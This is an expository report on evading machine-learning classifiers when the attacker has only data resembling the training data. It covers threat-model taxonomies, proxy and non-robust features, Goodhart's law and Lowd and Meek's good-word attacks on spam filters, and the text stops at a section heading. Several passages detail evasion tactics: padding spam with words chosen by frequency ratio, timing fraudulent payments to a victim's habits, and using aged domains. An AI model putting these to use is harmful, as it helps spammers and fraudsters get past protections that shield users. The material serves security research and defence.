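# Attacking a classifier with knowledge of its training data alone

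## What an attacker can know about a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into kinds of animal. Most are now built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples labeled with their correct categories, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. Evasion means changing an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it.

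Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on attacking classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while leaving it readable to people. Interest grew sharply a decade later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that image-recognition networks make similar mistakes when the changes are too small to see. Many studies since then have assumed that the attacker knows the classifier's internal numbers or can at least try inputs on it. Under some conditions, an attacker with neither can still succeed using only data that resembles the training data.

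### From features to a decision

A bare-bones spam filter has all the parts that matter. It turns each message into a list of features, which are measurable properties such as whether a certain word appears, how many links the text has, or whether the recipient has written to the sender before. Training attaches a weight to each feature. The filter multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds up the results:

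s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The filter blocks a message x if its score s(x) reaches a threshold t. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "winner" 1.5 and "meeting" −1, and t is 3. A message with "prize" and "winner" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 2.5, and the filter lets the same advertisement through.

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. The threshold trades one error against the other. Most people mind losing a real letter more than seeing an occasional advertisement, so the operator has a reason to set t high, and a high t leaves the spammer more room. (With t at 2, the filter would have caught the altered message too, along with more legitimate mail.)

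The word "meeting" is a proxy feature, a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but can change while the true label stays the same. The altered message is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it although its true label has not changed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary input and whether or not it succeeds. He concedes that the field has no agreed definition. The narrower definition fits spam and fraud better because the attacker starts with a message or payment that must still serve its purpose.

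The target model is the classifier the attacker wants to fool. The training distribution is the population of labeled examples from which the target's training set came. Engineers usually assume that the inputs a classifier receives in use are independent draws from that same population. Goodfellow points out that an attacker violates this assumption by choosing unusual inputs, which no longer follow the training distribution, and by sending one successful input repeatedly, which makes the inputs no longer independent.

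### The four components of knowledge

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) splits what an attacker might know into four components, κ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data, which in the example is a set of labelled messages. X is the feature set, meaning the properties the filter measures. The learning algorithm, f, includes the objective that training minimises. The parameters that training produces, w, are the weights, and the threshold belongs most naturally with them.

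The scheme plugs into a general recipe for an attack:

x* = the x′ in Φ(x) that maximises A(x′, y, κ)

Here x is the original input and y its true label. Φ(x) is the set of altered versions the attacker is able and willing to use, and A measures how well an altered version serves the attack, for instance how far it pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. What the attacker knows affects how they compute A. A spammer who has the weights can see that "meeting" lowers the score by exactly 1. A spammer without them has to use estimates, which Demontis and colleagues mark with a hat, writing ŵ for estimated parameters and D̂ for a substitute data set.

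The tuple does not include queries, the test inputs an attacker sends to the target to observe its answers. Queries are something the attacker does rather than knows, so they need a separate column.

| Attack | Training data | Feature set | Algorithm | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | optional | yes | yes | yes | optional |
| Query-based | no | rough idea | no | no | yes |
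| Surrogate fitted to the target's answers | inputs, with labels from the target | yes or a guess | a guess | estimates | yes |
| Surrogate without queries | the same or similar data | yes | a guess | estimates | no |
| Data-only | the same or similar data | yes | no | no | no |

In the formal scheme, a white-box attacker has all four components, and researchers study this attacker to find the worst case. For evasion, the training data adds little once the attacker has the parameters. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) lists the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, and its white-box entry does not include training data.

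Query-based attackers work by trial and error. If the target returns a confidence score, they can estimate which way to change each feature. If it returns only a label, they have to search along the boundary between the categories. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Even these attackers know something beforehand. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware author who inserts code that never runs, which has no effect on a detector that judges programs by watching them run. The malware author must at least find out what kind of feature the detector uses. Anyone who knows the classifier's task also knows roughly what kind of data it was trained on.

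A surrogate model is a model the attacker trains or downloads to stand in for the target, and an attack computed on a surrogate and then used on the target is a transfer attack. An attacker who uses a surrogate may still query the target. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the attacker fits a surrogate to the target's own probability outputs, computes changes on the surrogate over 50 steps and replays them against the target. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker trains a surrogate on public labelled data and never interacts with the deployed system. Goodfellow thinks the route without queries relies somewhat on luck, whereas an attacker who can query can work on making a closer copy. The route without queries depends on the tendency of models trained on similar data to pick up the same signals.

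The least equipped attacker in the table makes a data-only attack, an evasion attack computed from statistics of data without using any model or querying the target. A spammer who pads messages with words common in legitimate mail comes close to this. The attack suits people who have only a little data and people who have no way of testing. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) mention a malware author who wants to get past a victim's detector but has no direct access to it.

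Mahmood and colleagues warn that, in practice, a classifier that withstands white-box attacks often fails to withstand weaker attackers. Standard white-box methods follow the gradient, the slope that shows how the output changes as each feature changes. Some defences only hide or scramble the gradient. This stops those methods but does not correct the classifier's mistakes, so an attack computed on another model still succeeds. An attacker with full knowledge is still at least as strong as the others, since they could also build a surrogate. The error is to test a classifier only with gradient methods and then report that it is secure against every attacker.

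### Three ways to "know the training distribution"

An attacker who "knows the training distribution" may have any of three different things. The strongest is the training set itself, meaning the exact labelled examples the engineers used. An attacker can have this when the engineers trained the target on a public benchmark. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples* assumes the attacker has the training set, while Mahmood and colleagues give attackers who can also query the target between 1% and 100% of it. Even the full set is less useful to an attacker than the model's parameters. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of speech recognition, an attacker with the target's exact training data, architecture, starting point, training settings and defence procedure comes close to white-box strength but doesn't reach it.

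Fresh samples from the same source give an attacker less than the training data itself. They might be, for example, different messages from the same mail servers in the same months. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) includes the ability to draw such samples in its formal definition of an attacker without queries, and Demontis and colleagues describe it as the ideal case for their surrogate data. Fresh samples should work about as well as the originals for a signal spread widely through the population, but worse for quirks that the target picked up from particular training examples. Suya and colleagues put the original data and fresh samples into one category, "complete overlap", which makes the difference hard to study from their survey.

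An outsider can usually get related public data, such as other people's spam, a published set of old transactions, or photographs from the web. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, measures how much weaker an attack is when it relies on such data instead of the target's training data. They collected about 2 million images from services such as Flickr and Google, trained surrogates on cleaned subsets of them, and attacked models trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. An ensemble of four surrogates, each trained on 24 classes, reduced the targets' accuracy by 57.13% on average. The same four architectures reduced it by 67.50% when trained on ImageNet itself, with all of its 1,000 classes. For another ensemble of four, the figures were 58.11% and 71.93%.

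The comparison changes both the source of the images and the number of classes, so it does not isolate the effect of the data. But it supports the conclusions that results from attackers who share the target's training set overstate what an outsider could do, and that an outsider with roughly similar data can still do a great deal of damage, at least to image classifiers. Jalwana and colleagues found that nearly all the earlier transfer methods they reviewed had let the surrogate and target share data. Suya and colleagues regard plentiful, somewhat similar data as perhaps the most relevant practical case, but found little work on it.

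### Why "black-box" means so many things

Papers disagree on what "black-box" means. For Demontis and colleagues, a black-box attacker knows the features, collects substitute data and sends no queries. Biggio and Roli, who also co-wrote that paper, had earlier called nearly the same attacker "gray-box" and kept "black-box" for one who queries. Vassilev and colleagues follow the earlier usage and treat access to identically distributed data as a gray-box assumption. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), black-box adversaries can only submit inputs and read outputs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) includes a variety of black-box adversary that has access only to the training distribution.

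The term "pure black-box" is also ambiguous. *Beware the Black-Box* uses it for attacks in which the attacker has training data but cannot query the classifier. Jalwana and colleagues use it for a setting in which the attacker does not have the target's training data.

"Black-box" means only that the attacker doesn't know the classifier's parameters. The term doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the other three components or can send queries, so each group of researchers makes those assumptions to suit its own problem. In 2018, Goodfellow asked that papers state what access they give the attacker. Until they all do, someone assessing a data-only threat can't learn much from a "black-box" success rate without checking first whether the attacker sent queries and then whose data the attacker had.

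### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas poisoning inserts or alters training examples so that the trained classifier has faults that benefit the attacker. A poisoner therefore needs to be able to write to the training data D, while the evader considered here needs only to read D or similar data. The distinction is slightly less clear for filters that learn continually from incoming mail, because an evasive message sent today may become part of tomorrow's training set.

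Attackers who try to extract training data work in the opposite direction, from access to the model back to the data. They may try to reconstruct records or to find out whether a given person's record was in the training set, which researchers call membership inference. These are attacks on privacy, but Suya and colleagues expect that attackers could also use techniques for recovering data from models, or for copying the models themselves, to strengthen the adversarial examples used in evasion attacks.

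### The argument in four premises

Four premises underlie the claim that an attacker can use data like a classifier's training data to fool it, without seeing its parameters or querying it.

1. The training data contains proxy features. This would fail if every signal that predicts the label were bound to the thing itself, so that nobody could change the signal without changing the true label.
2. An attacker can find those proxies from similar data. This would fail if the attacker's data came from a population in which other signals predict the label, or if there were too little of it to tell a signal from chance.
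3. The target relies on the same proxies. This would fail if the target's builders had left those features out, or if training had settled on different signals that predict equally well.
4. The attacker can change the proxies at acceptable cost. This would fail if the changes spoiled the message or the fraud, or cost more than the attack brings in.

The second and third premises are easily confused. A spammer might correctly discover that "meeting" marks legitimate mail and gain nothing by using the word, because the filter looks only at the sender's address. The first and fourth premises also differ. An old bank account predicts honest use, and a thief could in principle take one over and still intend fraud, but a thief who needs one tonight may not be able to get it. The fourth premise requires a realisable attack, one that corresponds to a message, transaction or file that can exist and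 still serves the attacker.

None of the premises has to hold perfectly. A spammer who sends a million messages can tolerate a low success rate, though a thief with one stolen card perhaps cannot. But the argument does require that the data helps the attacker. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* sensibly checks this by comparing the computed changes with random changes of the same size. If random changes fool the target just as often, the attacker's knowledge has contributed nothing, however high the success rate.

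## Proxy features: signals that predict a label without being tied to it

Statistics can only partly test the first premise, that the training data contains proxy features. Anyone with enough labelled examples can count how often a property and a label occur together. But a property is a proxy only if the true label would stay the same when somebody changed the property on purpose. The counts don't settle this, because the examples record only what people actually sent or bought.

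### Useful, robust and non-robust features

People who study image classifiers avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance which changes leave the label unchanged. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built formal definitions on this basis in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They use two categories, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as the brightness of one pixel or how furry an image looks. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training distribution, which makes features comparable.

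A feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over the training distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right category and negative when it points to the wrong one, so a useful feature points the right way on balance. Because of the rescaling, ρ cannot exceed 1.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if it still points the right way after an attacker has done their worst:

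E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x. The minimum means that, for each input, the attacker picks the change that hurts this feature most.

A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ, even zero. The attacker can push its usefulness below zero, so that the feature points the wrong way on average. This condition is strict, because a feature whose usefulness falls from 0.9 to 0.05 under attack still counts as robust.

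Suppose that half of all mail is spam, and that "meeting" appears in 30% of legitimate messages and 2% of spam. Let y = +1 stand for spam, and let the feature be the absence of the word, rescaled as above. Its usefulness is 0.38. If senders may add the word to any message, the worst they can do is add it to all the spam, which lowers the average to −0.95, so the feature is non-robust. If they may change only the punctuation, the usefulness stays at 0.38 and the same feature is robust.

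So "non-robust" always means non-robust with respect to a chosen Δ. For images, researchers usually allow any change that alters the pixels by less than some small amount, because they assume people would not notice it. This is why non-robust features in images tend to look like noise when researchers isolate them, as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes. But a non-robust feature can also be easy to see, like the word "meeting" in an email. Email has no obvious counterpart to a small change in every pixel, so anyone applying the definition to a spam filter has to specify which changes a spammer can make.

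The definition also tests features one at a time. A real attacker must find one change that works against all the features the classifier uses, and a word that helps with one feature may hurt with another.

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition lets in some features they did not have in mind. Take a feature that the sender cannot alter by editing the text, such as whether the recipient has written to them before. Add to it something that is easy to alter and predicts nothing, such as whether the message has an even number of words. The sum still predicts the label, thanks to the part about the recipient, and if the word count has enough weight in the sum, an attacker can overturn it by adding one word. It qualifies as useful and non-robust even though nothing easy to alter predicts anything. An attacker studying the data would have no reason to suspect the word count. (Their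 experiments on images rule out this construction as an explanation of their own results.)

Some adversarial examples fool a network without directly using non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", and Ilyas and colleagues accept that they exist. A bug is a weakness of one trained model, so an attacker who has only the training data cannot expect to find it.

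### Causes, noise and legal proxies

A student who learns that a school selects by test score may respond by studying, which raises both the score and the student's knowledge. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) gives this example to show that a response to a classifier can be a real improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes causally between improvement, which changes the true outcome, and gaming, which changes only the prediction. Telling them apart requires asking what a given person's outcome would have been had they changed their original features in this way.

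That question separates proxy features from causal ones, because changing a causal feature changes the label. But the same measurement can behave both ways. Studying raises a student's test score along with their knowledge, while a stolen answer sheet raises only the score. A feature counts as a proxy if there is any way to change it without changing the label. Almost every measurable property meets this definition, so the first premise is easy to satisfy in this weak sense. Properties differ much more in how much effort the easiest such change takes.

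Another reason to expect proxies everywhere in spam and fraud detection is that the label causes the features. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) stresses the importance of this causal direction. In lending, a feature can cause the label. A borrower's income helps determine whether they repay, so earning more makes them a better risk. A spammer decides to advertise before writing the message, so adding words typical of honest messages doesn't make the intent honest.

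*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes one way an innocent word can come to predict a label, which is confounding, where two things occur together for some reason other than one causing the other. For example, colleagues write to each other about work and rarely send each other spam, so words about work predict that an email is legitimate. The paper contrasts such links with the link between "delicious" and a favourable review, which comes from what the word means. A link based on confounding may reverse in another setting, while one based on meaning fails, without an attacker, only if the meaning changes. An attacker can break both kinds. If the label is whether the writer liked the meal, a paid reviewer can write "delicious" without having liked it.

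To find out whether a classifier ignores a property that shouldn't matter, such as an actor's name in a film review, engineers have to change the property and see whether the output changes. They can't check this from the data alone. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that a model whose output never responds to such a change must satisfy certain statistical independence conditions, but a model that satisfies them can still respond to any degree.

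"Robust" has a second meaning in this literature. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) calls a feature robust if its relation to the label is the same in training and testing, and spurious if the relation varies. The word "meeting" would be robust in this sense if it predicted legitimate mail in every company and every year, but spammers could still add it to their messages.

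Unlike a proxy feature, overfitted noise is linked to the label only in the training set. Suppose engineers have 1,000 labelled messages and record 10,000 properties that have nothing to do with spam. By chance, about 16 of these will have a correlation with the label of at least 0.1, positive or negative, and a model may learn them. An attacker who collects another 1,000 messages will also find about 16, but nearly all of them will be different. Since ρ is an average over the whole distribution, all 10,000 properties have a usefulness of zero and none is a proxy feature. The word "meeting", at 0.38, would stand out in both samples.

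Lawyers use "proxy" differently. California's rules on automated hiring decisions, in force since October 2025, define it as a "characteristic or category closely correlated with" a protected category such as race, as Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1 2025* reports. A law that Illinois enacted in 2024 bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes, according to Pearlman, Slowik and Young in *Illinois the Latest State to Enact Legislation Regulating Employers' Use of AI*. A legal proxy stands in for a protected attribute, and lawmakers worry about people who cannot easily change it, whereas a proxy feature stands in for the label and is a concern because an attacker can change it too easily. A delivery zip code in a fraud detector could be both, because a thief can have the goods sent to an address in a better district while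 honest residents of the worse one keep getting their payments refused.

### Four cases from mail and payments

Ordinary business words are the clearest example of a proxy feature. An advertisement that contains "meeting", or ten such words, is still an advertisement. But if a spammer replaces the entire text with a real agenda, the message becomes legitimate and its label changes. Whether a property is a proxy can therefore depend on how much of the input changes with it.

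The age of the sender's domain is a harder case. If the spammers in the training data kept registering new domains, a filter may learn to treat a week-old domain as a sign of spam. A spammer can't backdate a registration, but can buy an old domain or register one now and wait a year, and the advertisement sent from it is still spam. Domain age is therefore a proxy feature by this report's definition. In the formal terms of Ilyas and colleagues, it is robust if Δ contains only edits to the message, but may be non-robust if Δ includes buying an old domain or waiting for a new one to age.

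A thief who cuts a fraudulent payment from $900 to $90 has still committed fraud, so the amount is a proxy for the label, but the thief has also given up 90% of the money. Making ten payments of $90 would recover it but create a new signal, the number of payments. Whether the amount is a proxy also depends on how the bank defines the label. If the classifier's job is to predict losses above $500, the amount is part of what the label means, and cutting it to $90 changes the label.

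A fraud classifier that uses a customer's usual purchase hour compares the time of a payment with the customer's habits. The comparison is a proxy because paying at the usual hour doesn't make a payment honest. A thief can't change the customer's habits but can easily change the time of the payment to match them, if the thief knows what they are. The thief can learn from general transaction data only when most people shop, and this customer may be a night nurse who shops at other hours. To choose the right time, the thief needs the customer's own purchase history.

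### A hundred weak signals and one strong one

Each of these signals is strong enough for a person to name. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a small mathematical model to show that signals too weak to be worth naming can together produce a very accurate classifier, and that a small change to each signal can ruin its accuracy.

Their model has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature. With particular numbers put in, it runs as follows:

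- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y the other 5%.
- Each of 100 weak features follows a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1, independently of the others.

The sign of a single weak feature matches the label about 58% of the time, since its mean of 0.2y is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. Averaging all 100 weak features keeps the mean at 0.2y but divides the variance by 100, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.1. The mean is now two standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A normal variable falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 97.7% of the time, which is more often than the strong feature does.

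The attacker moves every weak feature by 0.4 against the label, subtracting 0.4 when y is +1 and adding 0.4 when y is −1. This changes each feature's mean from 0.2y to −0.2y. Their average now typically lies two of its standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the classifier's accuracy drops to about 2.3%. A shift of 0.2 would have been enough to reduce the classifier to guessing. No altered value looks odd by itself, because 0.4 is less than half of a single feature's standard deviation.

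Adding features makes the attack more effective. With 400 weak features instead of 100, the average is right more than 99.99% of the time on unaltered inputs, but less than 0.01% of the time after the same shift of 0.4.

To compute the shift, the attacker needs to know which category their input belongs to and that each weak feature has a mean of 0.2 in one category and −0.2 in the other. The means are properties of the distribution, and a spammer knows that their message is spam. The attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights. If the target averaged only 50 of the weak features, its accuracy would be about 92%, and the same shift would cut that accuracy to about 8%. Tsipras and colleagues conclude that such changes will work across classifiers trained on separate samples from the distribution.

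The strong feature takes only the values +1 and −1, and a shift of 0.4 turns +1 into 0.6, which has the same sign. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under any shift smaller than 1. A designer can get higher accuracy only by giving up this robustness.

The best possible combination of the strong and weak features, judged on unaltered inputs, is right 99.2% of the time, but the shift of 0.4 lowers its accuracy to 9.8%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an error rate of δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% accurate.

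The shift makes the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of a −1 input, while its strong feature usually still points to +1. In unaltered data, this combination comes mainly from −1 inputs whose strong feature is among the wrong 5%. A very accurate classifier has to follow the weak features to get those inputs right, so it gets the attacked input wrong. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

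The model shows that proxies can make accuracy and safety conflict, but not that real data is structured this way. Ilyas and colleagues did later find in experiments that image networks learn from non-robust features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still uses the split between a few strong features and many weak ones to build its artificial data, and calls the result an approximation. The model also gives the attacker a lot of freedom, since all 100 weak features can move at once, each by exactly 0.4 and without penalty. In practice, a word is either in a message or not, and changing one property of a payment often changes another.

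Weak features can also mislead a classifier without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) documents non-robust features that push image classifiers towards wrong answers on unmodified photographs. In the numerical model, this corresponds to the 2.3% of ordinary inputs on which the weak features point to the wrong label.

### Goodhart's law with an opponent

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi give the popular version in *On the strength of goodhart's law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy feature that fails under attack looks like an example of this law, though only some of the mechanisms the law covers involve an opponent.

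Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, through optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. They describe a regulator who cannot observe the goal and so accepts whatever scores above a threshold on a metric. This is close to a spam filter, with the operator as regulator. They sort the effects into four classes:

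- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect metric also chooses for the metric's errors.
- Extremal: the relationship holds in the ordinary range and fails at extreme values.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks it.

Spam belongs to the adversarial class, specifically what they call adversarial misalignment, where the agent already has its own goal and acts knowing that the regulator will select by the metric. Spammers already wanted to reach inboxes before filters existed. Cobra effects are a separate category, in which the regulator's incentive gives people a new reason to act on the metric. The name comes from a story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

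Their simplest model of misalignment fits the word "meeting" well. The regulator's metric equals the goal plus some unrelated quantity X. The agent makes its own goal coincide with a high X, so when the regulator selects for the metric, it also selects for the agent's goal. In a spam filter, the metric is the legitimacy score, and the contribution of "meeting" to that score is part of X. The spammer puts the advertisement in messages where X is high.

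Goodhart himself has studied a problem even closer to evasion. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) consider prediction models whose training data is clean but whose inputs people later manipulate at a known cost. They propose fitting the model by evaluating each candidate set of weights on the inputs people would submit in response to it. This requires knowing the manipulation costs, which a bank can perhaps estimate for a payment but a mail provider can hardly know for every word.

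The analogy is limited because a Goodhart effect changes a relationship across a whole population, while evasion needs only one input. If a single spammer adds "meeting" to one message, the trick works because the word still predicts legitimate mail as well as before. The correlation collapses in next year's mail if most spammers do the same, and the word is then of little use to the filter or the spammers.

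The agent in Manheim and Garrabrant's account also knows which metric the regulator has chosen. A data-only attacker doesn't, and has to infer it from what predicts the label. Philosophical work on proxies doesn't address this problem either. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* analyses how maximising a proxy can harm what it stands for, but its model leaves out strategic interaction. Goodhart's law gives the attacker reason to expect a signal to fail under optimisation pressure, but they still have to find out which signals the data contains and how far to move them.

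## Attacks built from data statistics alone

To use a proxy feature, an attacker has to learn that it exists, which class it indicates and roughly how strongly. A data-only attacker can learn this only from counts in a sample of data. Counting works very well against some classifiers because their training is mostly counting.

### Estimating a word's weight

A naive Bayes filter judges a message by how often each of its words appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail. The "naive" part is the assumption that words occur independently of each other within each category. That assumption lets the filter add up the words' contributions on a logarithmic scale:

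log-odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

P(word | spam) is the fraction of spam messages that contain the word, and P(word | legitimate) is the same fraction for legitimate mail. The filter still computes a weighted sum, as the bare-bones filter does, but each weight is now the logarithm of the ratio of these two frequencies. Anyone with similar mail can estimate the weights by measuring the frequencies in it.

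A word that appears in 2% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam has a weight of log(0.001/0.02), or about −3.0 with natural logarithms. A log-odds score of 8 corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1 that a message is spam. Adding three such words to the message lowers its score to about −1, which corresponds to odds of nearly 3 to 1 that it is legitimate. Because the filter assumes that words occur independently, it adds all three weights in full even if the words nearly always occur together and so amount to one piece of evidence.

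An attacker with more data can estimate the weight more precisely. In 10,000 messages of each kind, the word would appear in about 200 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages, which gives an estimate usually between −3.6 and −2.4. With 1,000 of each kind, the expected counts are 20 and 1, and in 37% of such samples the word would not appear in the spam at all. The estimated weight would then be minus infinity, so the attacker would know that the word helps but not by how much.

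Counting also doesn't give the attacker the filter's threshold, or the weight the filter gives to properties the attacker has no data on, such as the sender's record. The attacker therefore knows which words to add but must guess how many are enough.

### Good words against two spam filters

Lowd and Meek (2005) ran the classic test of this attack in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but chooses them jointly to predict the labels as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, though it partly reflects users' labelling mistakes, and the filters were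 easier to fool in a brief trial at 5%.

They measured an attack by the number of words it takes to get the median blocked spam message past the filter, which means getting half of all blocked spam through. They tried three ways of choosing words without any feedback from the filter:

- The dictionary attack adds random words from an English dictionary.
- The frequent-word attack adds the commonest words in ordinary English.
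- The frequency-ratio attack adds words that are common in ordinary English relative to how often they appear in spam.

Lowd and Meek assumed that a spammer can easily collect spam but not other people's legitimate mail. They therefore took their spam counts from a public archive and used four substitutes for legitimate mail: 1987 Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English, and 1992 messages from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. They also tested two attacks that do query the filter, First-N and Best-N.

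| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed | Maximum entropy: words needed | Average queries (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | more words make it worse | more words make it worse | 0 |
| Frequent words, four sources | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio, Reuters | 112 | 735 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio, written English | 133 | 305 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 | 0 |
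| Frequency ratio, Usenet | 257 | 149 | 0 |
| Queries, First-N | 59 | 20 | 3,083 / 4,262 |
| Queries, Best-N | 29 | 9 | 61,982 / 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers were already padding their messages with them, which made such words more typical of spam than of legitimate mail. Adding frequent words helped, but the attacker would need around a thousand of them, since most common words are common in spam too. Ranking words by their frequency divided by their frequency in spam cut that number by a factor of about 3.5 to 14 against naive Bayes.

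The ratio attack did this with data that was not very similar to the filters' training data. It used 17-year-old newswire, or conversation, in place of legitimate mail, and still found words that Hotmail's users received mostly in legitimate mail. This is good evidence for the second premise, that an attacker can find proxy features from similar data, and it suggests that the data can be only loosely similar when the proxies are ordinary words.

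The figures of 112 and 149 words make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. They come from different sources, Reuters for one filter and Usenet for the other, and a spammer who can't test the filter can't know which source to pick. A spammer who chose Reuters would need 735 words against the maximum entropy filter. The safest choices were spoken English and Usenet, which needed at most 256 and 257 words against either filter. Lowd and Meek also extrapolated these counts from the typical weight of the words on each list, and did not pad real messages with the words to count how many got through.

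The two filters differ because they derive their weights from the word counts in different ways. The ratio attack copies the way naive Bayes computes its weights, and with the exact training data and settings it would reproduce them. A maximum entropy filter divides weight among words that occur together, so a word with an extreme frequency ratio may get a small weight because another word already provides the same evidence. An attacker cannot tell from the frequencies of single words how the weight was divided.

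Two attacks, First-N and Best-N, query the filter to find words that let spam through. Both start with a message that the filter only just blocks and add dictionary words to it one at a time. First-N stops when it has enough words that work, while Best-N goes on to find the strongest. Best-N needed about a quarter as many words as the best data-only list against naive Bayes (29 versus 112), and about a sixteenth as many against maximum entropy (9 versus 149). Lack of access therefore protected the maximum entropy filter much more than it protected naive Bayes. The maximum entropy filter was also more accurate on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but its strongest good word supplied 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through.

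Whether queries are worthwhile depends on the attacker's budget. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million spam messages delivered, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. The attacker also needs an account behind the filter. Lowd and Meek suggest using data to reduce the number of queries, by running Best-N only on the words with the most extreme frequency ratios.

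### Objections from the people who built filters

Paul Graham, who did much to popularise Bayesian spam filtering, argued in 2002 that padding spam with innocent words would fail because the most innocent words differ from person to person. They include the names of friends and terms from work, which a spammer can't know. Lowd and Meek's results don't refute this, because they trained one filter for all users. A filter trained on one person's mail has a different training distribution, which the attacker's general English matches less well.

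John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile filter project, reviewed the early evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In his own test, only 0.04% of spam messages padded with random words got through POPFile. In a test by Wittel and Wu, adding 50 common English words got a message past the SpamBayes filter but not past CRM-114. Critics pointed out that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters use heavily. When a filter relies on headers, an attacker who edits only the text has to outweigh the header evidence. Graham-Cumming concludes that carefully chosen words can work in some cases, which seems fair.

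Lowd and Meek found retraining to be an effective defence. They padded the spam in 5,000 of their test messages with words found by the query attacks, added multiple copies of these messages to the training data, and retrained. They then tested the attack on the other 5,000. Before retraining, padding got 63% to 87% of previously blocked spam past naive Bayes and nearly all of it past maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked padded spam at rates within 1.4% of their rates for unpadded spam before the attack.

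They rightly call this preliminary. The spammer in the experiment kept using the same word lists after the filter had changed, whereas a real spammer could recount the words. They also chose the number of copies using test data, which probably makes the result look better than it would be in use. And they tested retraining only against words found with queries, so Graham-Cumming's summary, that it prevented all the attack types, goes beyond what the experiment showed. Still, retraining could plausibly work against data-only attacks too. Once enough spam contains a good word, the word's frequency ratio falls, and the filter's next count will include that change while the attacker's old corpus will not. The advantage therefore goes to whoever recounts more often.

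Counting words can't help the defender much if the padding in a spam message looks like real mail. Lowd and Meek considered detecting lists of unrelated words but rejected the idea, because a spammer can search the web for paragraphs that contain many of the right words.

### Mutual information and a legal classifier

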